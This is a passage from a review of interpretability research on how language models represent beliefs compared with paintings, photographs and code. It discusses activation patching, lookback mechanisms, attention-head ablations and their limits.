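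The results for combinations are hard to explain if a single router handles everything non-actual. The routers for "believes" and "used to believe" have no effect on each other, while a subspace trained on suppositions has considerable control over beliefs, even though "believes" and "used to believe" are closer in meaning than belief and supposition.

The difference may come from the passages. The main transfer test uses passages with only two colours, so a subspace that only ruled out the real colour would work equally well for beliefs, dreams and suppositions. It would not work on a passage that contains both Alice's past belief and her present one, because neither has to match the real colour. Model size also differs, since the researchers tested combinations in models at least twice as large.

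Steele and colleagues consider these results consistent with separate routers for belief and reality. They suggest that non-actual contexts share a way of selecting colours that reality does not use. They acknowledge that nobody has tested whether two non-actual contexts, such as belief and painting, have separate routers.

Researchers could test this by training one router for belief and another for painting on passages that give a believed, a painted and a real colour, then using each router in place of the other. The two routers will probably differ somewhat, since a model that answers questions about both contexts correctly must distinguish them somehow. Belief would be a special case only if its router differed from the routers for painting and yesterday more than those two differ from each other.

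Some swaps may also have carried the colour itself instead of selecting a context. In the test on painted colours, the donor text contained the colour that counted as a success, which helps explain why even random directions often changed the answer. Subtracting the random rate doesn't fully correct for this, because training could find directions that carry the colour better than random ones do. Such a subspace would transfer between contexts because it carries the colour, just as the value slot transfers because it carries the value.

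This concern is greatest for Qwen2.5-3B. The researchers made its swaps at layer 34, after the attention heads in layers 31 to 33 that write the colours to the output. They ran a control with paintings, using donors with a different colour from the passage. The model switched to the painted colour in the passage and gave the donor's colour at most 13% of the time. This is good evidence that the model has a router for paintings. The same control on transfers from suppositions to beliefs would show whether the router is shared.

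A swap can also work through directions that the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) recommends checking for this by removing the part of the direction that cannot affect the output and testing whether the swap still works. The evidence for sharing in the 3B models comes from swaps, while the ablations of the belief and reality routers were done in 7B models.

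The choice of models is another weakness. Qwen2.5-3B cannot reliably keep a stated belief apart from a conflicting fact, so it may lack a mechanism for belief that larger models have. Pythia-2.8b has the highest transfer index but is the weakest of the three on related tasks. When a passage described two objects in two contexts, it answered correctly only 45% of the time, compared with 85% for Qwen. In another test with several contexts, it did no better than guessing. A model that tracks little more than "real" and "not real" would be expected to show a lot of sharing, which may be why Pythia's index is high. Three models are too few to confirm this, but the possibility weakens Pythia's index as evidence for a sophisticated general mechanism.

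Three larger models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, kept track of the real and painted colours of eight objects without confusing them. The ability is therefore not limited to small models, but correct answers cannot show whether larger models use the same router for belief as for painting.

Even the small models do not share every component across contexts. The attention heads that write colours to the output are in the same band of layers for each context, but the heads for different contexts overlap only partly, and the overlap varies between models. Contexts can therefore share a subspace at the question while using partly different heads to retrieve the colour.

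### Does the missing boundary confirm Fauconnier?

Steele and colleagues think the lack of a special boundary around belief confirms Fauconnier's theory. Fauconnier explains opacity by the Access Principle, which applies to all contexts, so they argue that a mechanism based on his theory should not treat belief differently from other contexts.

The result fits Fauconnier's theory, but it would favour that theory only if rival theories made the result less likely. Formal semantics does not clearly make it less likely, because it makes no claim about how anyone processes sentences. A model with only a crude switch between real and non-real colours would also handle belief in the same way as fiction, time and hypotheticals. The result counts most directly against the suggestion that language models have a separate processor for beliefs, as people do in Leslie's theory.

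The experiments also do not test the Access Principle. In his notes on mental spaces, Steele calls it "a routing claim" because a model has to select which counterpart of an object to read from. But the router in these experiments selects between two colours of one cup, whereas the principle concerns which cup a description such as "the red cup" refers to. A test of the principle would have to check whether the same directions control what a description refers to for paintings and for beliefs. Steele and colleagues acknowledge that their passages contain no descriptions that are ambiguous in this way and no pairs of names for one thing.

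The models also seem to keep less than the growing collections of information that Fauconnier describes. When a passage described two objects, the probe at a mention of one object decoded that object's colours only 7 percentage points better than the other's in Qwen, and 9 points better in Pythia. The difference disappeared after about 16 sentences of filler. Steele and colleagues infer that the models look up a colour in the earlier text when they need it, instead of keeping a lasting record of each context. Fauconnier's theory could allow for this, since it doesn't specify how a space is stored, but the finding doesn't support the idea that the models build the spaces he describes.

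The combinations of contexts fit his theory better. He holds that each new context builder opens a new space of the same kind, and the models use a new router with the same value slot. But formal semantics also handles "used to believe" by nesting one general kind of clause inside another, so this finding does not clearly favour either account.

No other group appears to have published a direct replication or reply by early December 2026. The public corpus makes replication easier, though it is not the exact data behind the published figures. The closest independent evidence is from Sahin and colleagues, who found in larger models that signals from stories about photographs or from Python code could shift answers about beliefs. This supports the claim that belief uses shared machinery, but a copied Python list is not a mental space in Fauconnier's sense, so the shared machinery may be a more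 general way of choosing between two values for one thing.

In the main transfer tests, the text always stated the belief. In a false-belief story, the reader usually has to infer what a character believes from what the character saw. A model could have a special step for this inference, even if it then stored and selected the result the same way it does a painted colour.

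## Whether working out a character's belief takes an extra step

Readers of the story about Maxi are never told that he thinks the chocolate is in the cupboard. They have to infer this from where he left it and the fact that he was away when his mother moved it. Maxi's belief is therefore derived, whereas the belief in "Anna believes the cup is blue" is asserted. To derive a belief, a language model has to combine what happened with which events the character knows about.

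Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct work out what a character believes. They wrote a set of short stories called CausalToM. In one, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what Bob or Carla believes is in one of the containers. Its instructions are to answer "unknown" if that character neither filled the container nor saw someone fill it.

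### How the model finds the right drink

The models give each character, container and drink an ordering ID, which records whether it came first or second of its kind. In this story, Bob, the bottle and beer are number 1, and Carla, the cup and coffee are number 2. The IDs do not depend on the words, so Carla would be character 1 if the story mentioned her first.

Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The model answers in four steps:

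1. While reading the story, it gathers the IDs "character 2" and "container 2" at the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call these the address.
2. At the question, it copies the same two IDs from "Carla" and "cup" to the last token. This copy is the pointer.
3. The pointer matches the address at "coffee", and attention heads copy the ID "drink 2" from there to the last token.
4. "Drink 2" now serves as a pointer. It also leads to "coffee", and this time attention heads copy the drink itself.

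A lookback is a step in which the model uses a pointer to find a matching address and retrieve what is stored beside it. Step 3 is the binding lookback, and step 4 is the answer lookback.

The matching uses the ordinary workings of attention. A head computes a query from the activation $r_t$ at the current token and a key from the activation $r_s$ at each earlier token. The attention that token $s$ receives is proportional to

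$$\exp\left(\frac{(W_Q r_t)\cdot(W_K r_s)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are matrices learned in training and $d$ is the length of the query. If the pointer produces a query that closely matches the key produced by the address, most of the head's attention goes to "coffee".

The researchers tested these steps by copying activations between stories, with 80 pairs of stories per experiment. One experiment separates the ID of the drink from the drink itself. The donor story reverses the order and changes the drinks, so that Carla fills her cup with tea before Bob fills his bottle. The researchers copied the activation at the last token into the original story, where the right answer is "coffee". When they copied it after layer 56 of Llama-3-70B's 80 layers, the answer became "tea", as expected if the activation already held the drink. But when they copied it between layers 34 and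 52, the answer became "beer", which is the right answer in neither story. At those layers the activation evidently encoded "the first drink", which is beer in the original story.

In another experiment, the researchers swapped the IDs at the words for the characters and containers. The swap alone did not change the answer, because the pointer and the address changed together and still matched. When the researchers also held the activations at the drinks fixed, so that only the pointer changed, the model named the other drink. A model that simply linked "Carla" to "coffee" would probably not behave this way.

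### When one character sees what another does

So far, the model has only had to track who put what where. The question "What did Carla put in the cup?" would have the same answer as the question about her belief, and the same two lookbacks could find it. On their project page, Prakash and colleagues credit the discovery of ordering IDs to earlier work on sentences such as "Box Z contains coffee", which involve no beliefs.

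Beliefs matter more in a second version of the story, which adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions but Carla cannot observe his. Bob should now believe that the cup contains coffee, although he did not fill it. If he could not see Carla, the answer would be "unknown". Prakash and colleagues propose that the model handles this with a third lookback, in which it creates a visibility ID at the sentence about who can see whom. A pointer at the question then uses this ID to retrieve information about the character being watched.

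To test this, they took stories in which Bob cannot see Carla and copied in activations from stories in which he can:

| Where they copied activations | Layers at which "unknown" changed to the drink |
|---|---|
| The sentence about who can see whom | 10 to 23 |
| The question and answer tokens | after 31 |
| Both places together | from 10 onwards |

Between layers 24 and 31, changing either place alone was not enough. Prakash and colleagues infer that the address was at one place and the pointer at the other, so changing only one stopped them from matching. We would also see this gap if attention heads copied the information to the question gradually, so that only part of it had arrived by these layers. The experiment therefore shows that the model carries information about visibility from that sentence to the question, but gives weaker evidence that it does so by matching IDs.

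The researchers are also unsure what information this lookback retrieves. They suspect it is the ordering ID of the character being watched, which would let the model answer a question about Bob by using Carla's address. They could not distinguish this from other possibilities in stories with only two characters. They also tried stories with three characters, but none of the three models could reliably take visibility into account in them.

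No character in CausalToM has a false belief, because each container is filled only once and a character who misses the event has no belief about what is inside. Prakash and colleagues therefore tested Llama-3-70B on BigToM, an existing set of stories with both true and false beliefs, and found similar effects at similar layers. They call this evidence preliminary because the BigToM stories are harder to vary one detail at a time.

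Newer models also show some sign of rereading. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) tested Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B on questions about beliefs concerning other people's beliefs. When the models answered correctly, hiding the paragraph with the relevant event lowered the log-probability of the answer by 12 to 17, making the answer at least 160,000 times less probable. When they mistakenly answered a shortened version of the question, such as what Anna thinks instead of what Anna thinks Ben thinks, they usually relied most on the paragraph that answered the shortened version. However, hiding the only paragraph that contains an answer would hurt performance on almost any question, so these results do not show that the models use a visibility lookback.

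### Comparing asserted and derived beliefs

Steele and colleagues directly compared derived and asserted beliefs. In a passage about a derived belief, for example, Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. The model then has to complete "Carol thinks the cup is". In the passages about asserted beliefs, the text states what the character believes.

They used DAS to find one subspace that controls the answer for asserted beliefs and another for derived beliefs. In base models, each subspace kept between 0.74 and 0.97 of its effect when applied to the other kind of belief, while random subspaces had no effect. The two subspaces share only about three of their eight dimensions, and even their closest directions have cosines of only 0.53 to 0.59.

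In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, transfer from asserted to derived beliefs fell to 0.47, while transfer from derived to asserted beliefs was 0.89. Steele and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning adds something to how the model represents derived beliefs. But the instruction-tuned OLMo-2-7B did not show this imbalance, so instruction tuning does not always cause it.

They conclude that asserted and derived beliefs end up in the same value slot. How much this tells us about belief depends on where they swapped the activations. They say they did it at the token that holds the value, but a worked example places the swap "at the moment of answering". If they swapped activations at the word "blue" in "Anna paints the cup blue", the model had not yet processed what Carol sees, so the activation could not mark blue as the colour she believes the cup to be. If they swapped them at the last token, the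 subspace may hold whatever colour the model is about to name. On either reading, the transfer shows that the model represents the colour similarly for asserted and derived beliefs, and we already know that it represents real colours that way too.

A further experiment changed only the text. When Carol saw Ben instead of Anna, Qwen2.5-7B switched to Ben's colour in 99% of cases, Qwen2.5-14B in 98.5% and Mistral-7B in 99.5%. When the researchers added a sentence about visibility to a passage that asserted a belief, both Qwen models kept the same answer in every case, and Mistral did so in 95% of cases.

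So the models use visibility only when the text hasn't already given the belief. Any system that answered both kinds of question correctly would do the same, so the result shows that derived beliefs require extra information but not how the models process it. Steele and colleagues attribute the processing to the visibility lookback, but acknowledge that they have not located it in their own models. The lookback experiments used instruction-tuned models with at least 14 billion parameters and are worth repeating on the smaller base models.

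A character's belief can also depend on both what the text states and what the character sees. In a test of GPT-4o-mini, the text stated what colour a character believed an object to be, then described someone painting it another colour. If the character saw this happen, the model gave the new colour 91% of the time. If not, it gave the stated colour 84% of the time. When the text restated the original belief after the character had watched the object being painted, the model always gave the stated colour. It therefore did not follow a fixed rule that what a character sees overrides what the text says.

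### How model size and prompting affect the ability

Steele and colleagues report that models begin to use what a character saw between 3 and 7 billion parameters. All three models with about 3 billion parameters had trouble with the passages about Carol. Pythia-2.8b tended to repeat the last colour, and its accuracy halved when the painter Carol saw went first. Falcon3-3B was unreliable in either order. Qwen2.5-3B was right 87% of the time, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between the two orders. Three 7B models from different families did well in both orders. Only Qwen was tested at both sizes, so the other comparisons mix the effect of size with differences between families. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), a study of 41 open-weight models, also found that larger models are more sensitive to what characters know.

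Part of the change between 3B and 7B comes from prompting, because the order no longer affected Qwen2.5-3B when the prompt included four worked examples. The small model could apparently already use visibility, but needed the examples to do so consistently.

The accuracy figures from Prakash and colleagues put the boundary elsewhere:

| Model | No character sees the other | The text says who sees whom |
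|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 95% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 87% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96% | 91% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 95% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 88% | 97% |

Qwen2.5-7B almost always answers correctly about Carol but gets only 6% of the harder CausalToM questions right. CausalToM comes with a list of instructions and sometimes requires the answer "unknown", which puts base models at a disadvantage. Instruction tuning more than doubles the 14B model's score on these questions. There is therefore no single size at which models acquire the ability.

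Prompting still matters for recent models that process images as well as text. *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (2026) found that six GPT models and Qwen3.8-27B chose differently when asked what another person could see, but detected no such effect in grok-4.6 or Muse Glimmer-30B.

### Does the extra step belong to belief?

A text can also leave a painted colour for the reader to work out, for example by saying which of two cups the artist copied. For a supposition, it can say which of two conditions holds. Steele and colleagues repeated their comparison of asserted and derived values for both contexts in Qwen2.5-14B:

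| Context | Transfer from asserted to derived | Transfer from derived to asserted |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Supposition | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| Painting | 0.64 | 0.51 |

Asserted and derived values overlap in all three contexts. Differences between the rows are harder to interpret, because the large imbalance for suppositions disappeared in Mistral-Small-24B.

They then applied subspaces from one context to another. Transfer averaged 0.88 when both values were asserted or both were derived, and 0.72 when one was asserted and the other derived. The subspace for derived beliefs transferred to derived painted colours at 0.996, but to asserted beliefs at 0.79. In this model, then, a derived belief resembles a derived painted colour more than it resembles an asserted belief.

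This counts against the idea that deriving a belief leaves a trace found only in beliefs. But the trace may have little to do with derivation, because the passages about derived beliefs mention two colours and those about asserted beliefs mention one. If the painting passages differ in the same way, the subspaces may reflect a choice between two colours. Passages such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. Ben believes the cup is red" would help separate the explanations, because they contain two colours but state both beliefs outright. The figure of 0.996 also comes from a single model.

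Deriving values can be difficult even when nobody's beliefs are involved. In another test, models had to keep track of the real and painted colours of eight objects. GPT-4.1, Claude, Gemini and Llama-70B made no mistakes when the text stated the painted colours, and scored between 90% and 100% when they had to work them out from a rule. Llama-8B scored 31% with the rule. A model that does worse on derived beliefs than on stated ones may therefore have trouble deriving values in general.

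Beliefs reflect some events and not others, and so do many things without minds, although this seems more particular to belief. In one pair of stories from Sahin and colleagues, Alice dyes her brown hair violet. Her friend Jennifer still thinks it is brown if Alice has not told her, and Alice's ID card still shows it as brown if the photographer took the picture beforehand. To give the right color, a model has to work out whether Jennifer learned of the change, or whether the photograph was taken after it.

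A photograph doesn't change after it is taken, but Jennifer can learn about the new colour later by seeing Alice, hearing from a friend or noticing violet dye in the bathroom. She might also hear something false and have to decide whether to believe it. Sahin and colleagues have not tested stories in which a character receives several pieces of information, and CausalToM contains none. If models have a step used only for beliefs, that step may be combining such evidence, which existing experiments have barely tested.

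Even then, the right comparison would be with something that also changes over time. A warehouse's stock screen might show a crate in bay 4 because nobody scanned it when it moved to bay 7. Like Jennifer, the screen can be wrong about the present, and a later scan can correct it. Researchers could give a model two matching stories, one about the screen and one about a worker who missed the move, then copy the activations that carry "missed the move" from one story to the other. If the copied activations changed the answer just as they do between two stories of the same kind, the model would be using the same signal for both.

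A failure to transfer would be harder to interpret. Prakash and colleagues found that Llama-3-70B stored the pointer to the answer in quite different subspaces for CausalToM and BigToM stories, although both sets are about beliefs.

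## Whether false-belief answers use attention heads reserved for belief

When a language model answers a question about where Maxi will look for his chocolate, attention heads have to bring the location from the story to the last token of the question. Some of these heads might work only on beliefs. To show this, a researcher has to disable them or replace their output, and find that the model's answers about beliefs change while its answers about things without minds, such as photographs and films, stay largely the same. Several studies of theory of mind in language models have tested only answers about beliefs.

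Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) trained linear probes on the attention heads of Mistral-7B-Instruct. In one of their stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker then replaces it with almond milk, and Noor either sees this or doesn't. The researchers followed each story with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" and probed the heads at the last token. Many heads carried information about whether the statement was true. Most heads carried no information about whether Noor would believe it, but probes on a small group in the middle layers predicted this with over 80% accuracy.

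They then pushed the heads' outputs in the direction that the probes associated with false statements that Noor believes. Accuracy on false beliefs rose from 33% to 66%, while a random direction had no effect. Accuracy on true beliefs fell from 95% to 85%, so part of the effect was a bias towards outdated answers. But the push also helped the model tell the two cases apart, since it answered both versions of a story correctly 58% of the time, up from 31%.

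Every story in this experiment was about what a person believes. An old photograph of the pitcher would also show oat milk, and the same direction might pick out statements that match such a photograph but not the facts.

Later studies extended this work without settling that question. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, probed models of several sizes and found that larger and fine-tuned models represent other people's beliefs better, although small changes to the prompt can disrupt these representations. Their control tasks checked that the probes were not exploiting accidental correlations, but did not test whether the representations also serve photographs. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, studied models that process images as well as text. They found attention heads that distinguish what different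 observers know, and improved the models' answers by adjusting those heads. These heads might also distinguish recordings, such as those from two security cameras that captured different parts of the same events.

### Replacing one head at a time

Sahin and colleagues compared stories about belief with matching cases about things that have no mind. In one belief story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and then Bob moves the truck to Juniper Lane. In the matching photograph story, someone photographs the truck before Bob moves it. The Python version copies a list and then changes the original.

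Each version is paired with one in which the information stays up to date: Alice watches Bob move the truck, the photographer arrives after the move, or the second variable is another name for the original list. Sahin and colleagues call a belief, photograph or variable "diverged" if it keeps the old value after the world, or the original list, has changed.

To find heads that signal divergence, they used pairs of stories with the same correct answer:

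- **Donor:** The truck is on Elm Avenue. Alice drives away, and Bob moves it to Juniper Lane.
- **Recipient:** The truck is on Juniper Lane. Bob moves it to Elm Avenue while Alice watches.

Alice thinks the truck is on Elm Avenue in both stories, so if a head carries only the answer, copying its output from the first story into the second should change nothing. But if the head signals that Alice's information is out of date, the copied output should make the model treat her as if she had missed the move in the second story. The model should then shift towards "Juniper Lane", which is the wrong answer to both stories.

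The score for a head is the change in the difference between the two logits:

$$s = (\ell'_{\text{Juniper}} - \ell'_{\text{Elm}}) - (\ell_{\text{Juniper}} - \ell_{\text{Elm}})$$

Here $\ell$ is an answer's logit before the replacement and $\ell'$ is its logit afterwards. A positive score means the replacement moved the model towards "Juniper Lane". To find heads that retrieve the answer, the researchers used other pairs, in which the two stories had different locations but Alice's information was out of date in both or in neither.

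In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the heads that signal divergence are mostly in layers 29 to 35 of 48, and the heads that retrieve the answer are in layers 36 to 46. The two groups overlap little. Across all 1,920 heads, the correlation between divergence and retrieval scores was only 0.21.

The researchers also tested pairs in which both divergence and the answer changed. A head's score on these pairs was close to the sum of its scores for each change alone, with a correlation of 0.98. This suggests that the model answers in two stages, first determining whether Alice's information is out of date and then retrieving a location. Google's Gemma-2-27B-it also has divergence heads in lower layers than its retrieval heads, and its correlation for the sum is 0.99.

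### The same heads for photographs and code

Both groups of heads also matter for photographs and Python. The table gives the correlations between tasks across all the heads in Qwen:

| Tasks compared | Scores for divergence | Scores for retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Belief and photograph | 0.763 | 0.957 |
| Belief and code | 0.867 | 0.706 |
| Photograph and code | 0.851 | 0.721 |

Similar wording does not explain the overlap in the divergence heads. The belief and photograph stories share trucks, streets and hair dye, yet the belief scores are closer to the Python scores than to the photograph scores. Content seems to matter more for retrieval, where the belief and photograph scores are almost identical and the code scores are further away. Much of the retrieval is not about representations. When a story mentioned neither a belief nor a photograph and the question only asked where the truck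 is, the retrieval scores had a correlation of 0.907 with those for belief.

A few heads could still be reserved for belief despite these correlations. Most of the 1,920 heads have little effect on any task, so a small number of strong heads largely determine the correlations. In the divergence test, 49 heads had a statistically significant effect on beliefs and only 19 on photographs. At least 30 heads therefore had a significant effect on beliefs but not on photographs.

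Some of those 30 might work only on beliefs. Others may have affected photographs too weakly to pass the test, especially since the threshold was higher for photographs (0.59 logits) than for beliefs (0.42). In Gemma, the test found 38 heads for belief and 47 for photographs, which doesn't support the idea that belief needs extra heads.

### Moving the signal between tasks

The same head could matter for both beliefs and photographs but send a different signal for each. Sahin and colleagues tested this on 22 heads in Qwen that had strong effects on divergence in the belief stories. For each head, they calculated the average difference between its output when information was out of date and its output when it was current. They did this separately for beliefs, photographs and code, which gave each head three directions.

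The researchers then added these directions to the heads' outputs while the model answered questions about beliefs. This should make the model treat Alice as having seen the move if she had missed it, and as having missed it if she had seen it. The belief directions moved the logits towards the expected answer by 20.9 more than random directions of the same size did. A shift of 20.9 logits multiplies the odds of one answer against the other by more than a billion. The directions from photographs moved the logits by 23.2, and those from Python by 15.6.

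Reversing the directions reversed the effect. When the researchers gave each head another head's direction, the effect almost disappeared, so the result depends on matching each direction to its own head.

Signals also transferred to questions about photographs and code, but less well. The next table compares each effect with that of the task's own directions:

| Questions about | Belief directions | Photograph directions | Code directions |
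|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photographs | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

The first row is the most direct evidence against a signal reserved for belief. Directions taken from stories about photographs worked at least as well as directions taken from stories about beliefs, even though the belief directions had the advantage of being tested on the same questions the researchers used to calculate them.

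The other rows suggest that the three tasks share only part of the signal. A direction from the Python task had less than a quarter of the normal effect on photographs. The heads may combine a common signal with a task-specific one, or later layers may respond to the same signal differently depending on the text. All 22 heads were chosen from the ranking for beliefs, so the experiment does not show how well signals transfer in the heads that matter most for photographs or Python.

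A large shift in logits does not always change the answer. In a second experiment, Sahin and colleagues changed the whole activation at the last token after layer 41, just before 26 of the retrieval heads. The change was four times the average difference between false-belief and true-belief questions.

| Change | Average shift in logits | Answers that switched to the other location |
|---|---|---|
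| Subtracted on false-belief questions | 13.5 | 5.3% |
| Added on true-belief questions | 5.4 | 31.1% |

The larger shift changed fewer answers, presumably because the model was much more certain about the false-belief questions to begin with. The directions clearly influence the model, but even four times the usual difference between true and false beliefs did not reverse most answers.

In this experiment, the retrieval heads gave more attention to the correct location in the story before the change and more to the other location afterwards. Restoring these heads' original queries, which select the tokens they draw from, undid 21% of the shift on false-belief questions and 58% on true-belief questions, compared with 5% and 7% for other heads in the same layers. The signal therefore works partly by controlling which tokens the later heads attend to, much like the pointers in a lookback, but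 it must also affect the answer in other ways.

When the researchers added the direction while the model answered basic questions about where something was, which did not involve beliefs, the average probability of the correct answer also fell, from 0.90 to 0.63. A signal reserved for other people's beliefs should not have affected these answers, although a change this strong may also cause some general disruption.

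### What the shared signal might be

In all the belief and photograph stories, the outdated location comes first and the current one second. The divergence heads might therefore signal "use the first location" rather than "this information is out of date". Sahin and colleagues could separate these explanations in Python, where they could move the relevant element around the list and add unrelated code before or after it.

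They ran 144 such programs and compared the heads' outputs. The outputs were similar mainly when two programs both used a copy or both used a second name for the original list. Whether two programs matched in this way had a correlation with output similarity of 0.85 for heads chosen using code and 0.78 for heads chosen using belief stories. No measure of position had a correlation above 0.30.

In a second set of programs, position matched the outputs better than copying did. The researchers therefore replaced heads' outputs between programs in which the correct answer was at the same position. The effect was still between 89% and 99% of its usual size. Position may influence these heads, but it does not explain their effect on Python questions. For the stories, it remains hard to tell whether position or copying explains the effect.

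The second set of programs also showed that "out of date" may not be quite the right description. Consider this code:

```
a = ['D', 'R', '8']
b = a.copy()
a[1] = 'S'
```

Only the middle element of `a` has changed, so `a[0]` and `b[0]` are both still `'D'`. The heads' outputs reflected whether a question was about a separate copy, even when the element it asked about had not changed. After accounting for this, the researchers found no reliable sign that the outputs reflected whether the element itself differed.

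If the heads do the same with beliefs, they may mark Alice's information as separate from the world even when she is right. Researchers could test this with a story in which Alice misses one change, then ask the model what she believes about something that stayed the same. For example, Bob moves the truck while she is away but keeps selling tacos, and the question is what Alice thinks the truck sells.

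The three tasks also cover only one way of being wrong, in which information that was once correct becomes outdated. *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of another. Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and reads the label without looking inside, so she believes the bag contains chocolate. Her belief is false from the start.

A mechanism that detects missed updates would not help the model work out what Sam believes. The label would be a good control, like the misleading signs in the studies of children, because the model could be asked both what is in the bag according to the label and what Sam thinks is in it.

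Sahin and colleagues caution that finding no belief-specific heads does not show that a model has none. They replaced outputs only at the last token, so they would have missed a head that acts earlier, while the model is processing the story. By the end of the food-truck story, the model must have encoded whether Alice saw Bob move the truck. Prakash and colleagues could change a model's answer by copying activations at the sentence about who can see whom, well before the question.

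The attention heads that process a sentence like "Alice sees Bob moving the truck" might be reserved for what people see and know. Researchers could test this by replacing the heads' outputs at that sentence and comparing the effect with that of replacing them at a sentence that says when a photographer took a picture.

### Units that respond more to beliefs than to photographs

A researcher can also search for parts of a model that respond more strongly to beliefs, instead of testing whether the same heads serve both tasks. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) did this in *The LLM Language Network*, using stories that neuroscientists use to locate brain regions for theory of mind. Ten stories were about false beliefs, and ten were about photographs, maps or signs that showed something outdated or misleading.

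The researchers ran ten instruction-tuned models on these stories and recorded the activations after each layer. They call each number in these activations a unit, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 131,072 units. They selected the 1% of units that responded most strongly to beliefs compared with photographs, set them to zero, and tested the models on questions about where characters think an object is.

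In four of the ten models, this lowered accuracy more than removing random units did. In the other six, there was no clear difference. AlKhamissi and colleagues used a similar method to find units for language, comparing sentences with strings of nonsense words. Removing those units damaged language performance in all ten models they tested.

The mixed result might mean that only some models have specialised units for theory of mind. The four positive cases do not show that the units are reserved for belief, because the researchers used photographs to choose the units but measured the damage only on questions about true and false beliefs. If the four models also became worse at questions about photographs, the units would serve both.

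The selection is weak evidence of specialisation, because every model has a top 1% of units that respond most strongly to the belief stories. With only ten stories of each kind, the selected units might be responding to people searching for things, or to the absence of words about cameras, rather than to belief. The models had at most 13 billion parameters, and AlKhamissi and colleagues note that larger ones could be more specialised.

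### A few sensitive parameters

Wu and colleagues looked for specialised parameters by estimating how sensitive answers to false-belief problems were to each parameter, then excluding those that also mattered most for predicting ordinary text. They replaced the remaining sensitive parameters with an average value. Changing as little as 0.001% of the parameters lowered scores in most models, whereas changing the same number of randomly chosen parameters had almost no effect.

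The detailed scores do not fit the idea that a small part of the model is reserved for theory of mind. The table shows accuracy on false beliefs like Sam's and average accuracy across eight types of question about true and false beliefs.

| Model | False beliefs about contents | Average over all eight types |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 66% → 32% | 62% → 49% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 88% → 96% | 61% → 52% |
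| Qwen2.5-7B | 55% → 25% | 67% → 43% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 19% → 55% | 38% → 38% |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 74% → 73% | 62% → 63% |

In two of these models, the change improved answers about false beliefs like Sam's. Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost accuracy mainly on questions about characters who knew the truth. The figures probably also exaggerate the typical damage, because the researchers tried many versions of the change on each model and reported the one that lowered the scores most.

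The comparison stories were all about people with true beliefs, so they cannot show whether the change affects reasoning about beliefs differently from reasoning about photographs. But Wu and colleagues also ran two tests that require no reasoning about minds. After the change, most models that had lost accuracy on beliefs also got worse at repeating a passage word for word and at MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. These results count against the idea that the parameters are reserved for belief.

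Their own explanation concerns how a model tracks word order. Most current models use rotary position encoding, which rotates the queries and keys in each attention head by an angle that depends on the token's position. The sensitive parameters strongly affect this step. Many heads normally put most of their attention on the first token when there is nothing in particular to retrieve. Changing the parameters weakened this pattern and spread attention to unsuitable words. Jamba does not use rotary encoding, and the researchers found no set of parameters in it that seriously damaged its answers about beliefs when changed.

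The journal version appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in August 2025, according to a news release from Stevens Institute of Technology. In the release, one of the researchers says that models use patterns for tracking word positions to form internal "beliefs". A more modest reading is that a model has to keep track of where the words are to follow a story about Sam, or to repeat a paragraph.

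### Would the same heads work for a film?

Wang and colleagues found a much cleaner split in Pythia-1B. Removing one attention head worsened the model's answers about what James believes, and removing three others worsened its answers about the facts when the text had just mentioned his conflicting belief.

To select these heads, they began with those whose parameters strongly influenced the answers and discarded any that mattered for ordinary factual questions. They counted a result as successful only if removing the heads lowered accuracy by at least 30 percentage points on the target questions and by at most 10 on the others, with little effect on the prediction of general text. They also compared each result with those from 20 random sets of heads.

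These checks make general damage an unlikely explanation, but none of the questions was about a film, a picture or a label.

The head for James's belief may just help the model copy earlier text. The prompts from Wang and colleagues first state where James believes the World Cup final is held, then repeat much of the same wording up to the city. The model can fill in the city by finding the earlier "final is held in" and repeating what came next. Transformers commonly contain attention heads that do this, called induction heads, which work on any repeated text, whether or not it mentions a belief.

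The position of the heads in other models fits this explanation. Wang and colleagues list one head for attributed beliefs in each of these models, with layers numbered from 0:

| Model | Layer of the head for attributed beliefs | Number of heads for facts |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 4 | 3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 5 | 25 |
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 3 |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 3 |
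| Qwen2.5-3B | 5 | 9 |

All the heads for attributed beliefs are in the first six layers, and in the two smallest Qwen models they are in the first layer. A head in the first layer receives each token before attention has added anything from the rest of the text. It can respond to the word "believes" or find a repeated word, but nothing has yet combined James, his belief and Los Angeles into one representation. Later layers may need the head's output to report the belief, but the head itself is unlikely to be where the model represents what James thinks.

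The order in which the abilities develop is also consistent with copying. After 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, Pythia-1B could already report attributed beliefs well, while its ability to give the fact despite a conflicting belief developed later and more gradually. Copying a city from the text may be easier to learn than ignoring it and recalling another. This evidence is only suggestive, since a genuine ability to report beliefs could also appear early.

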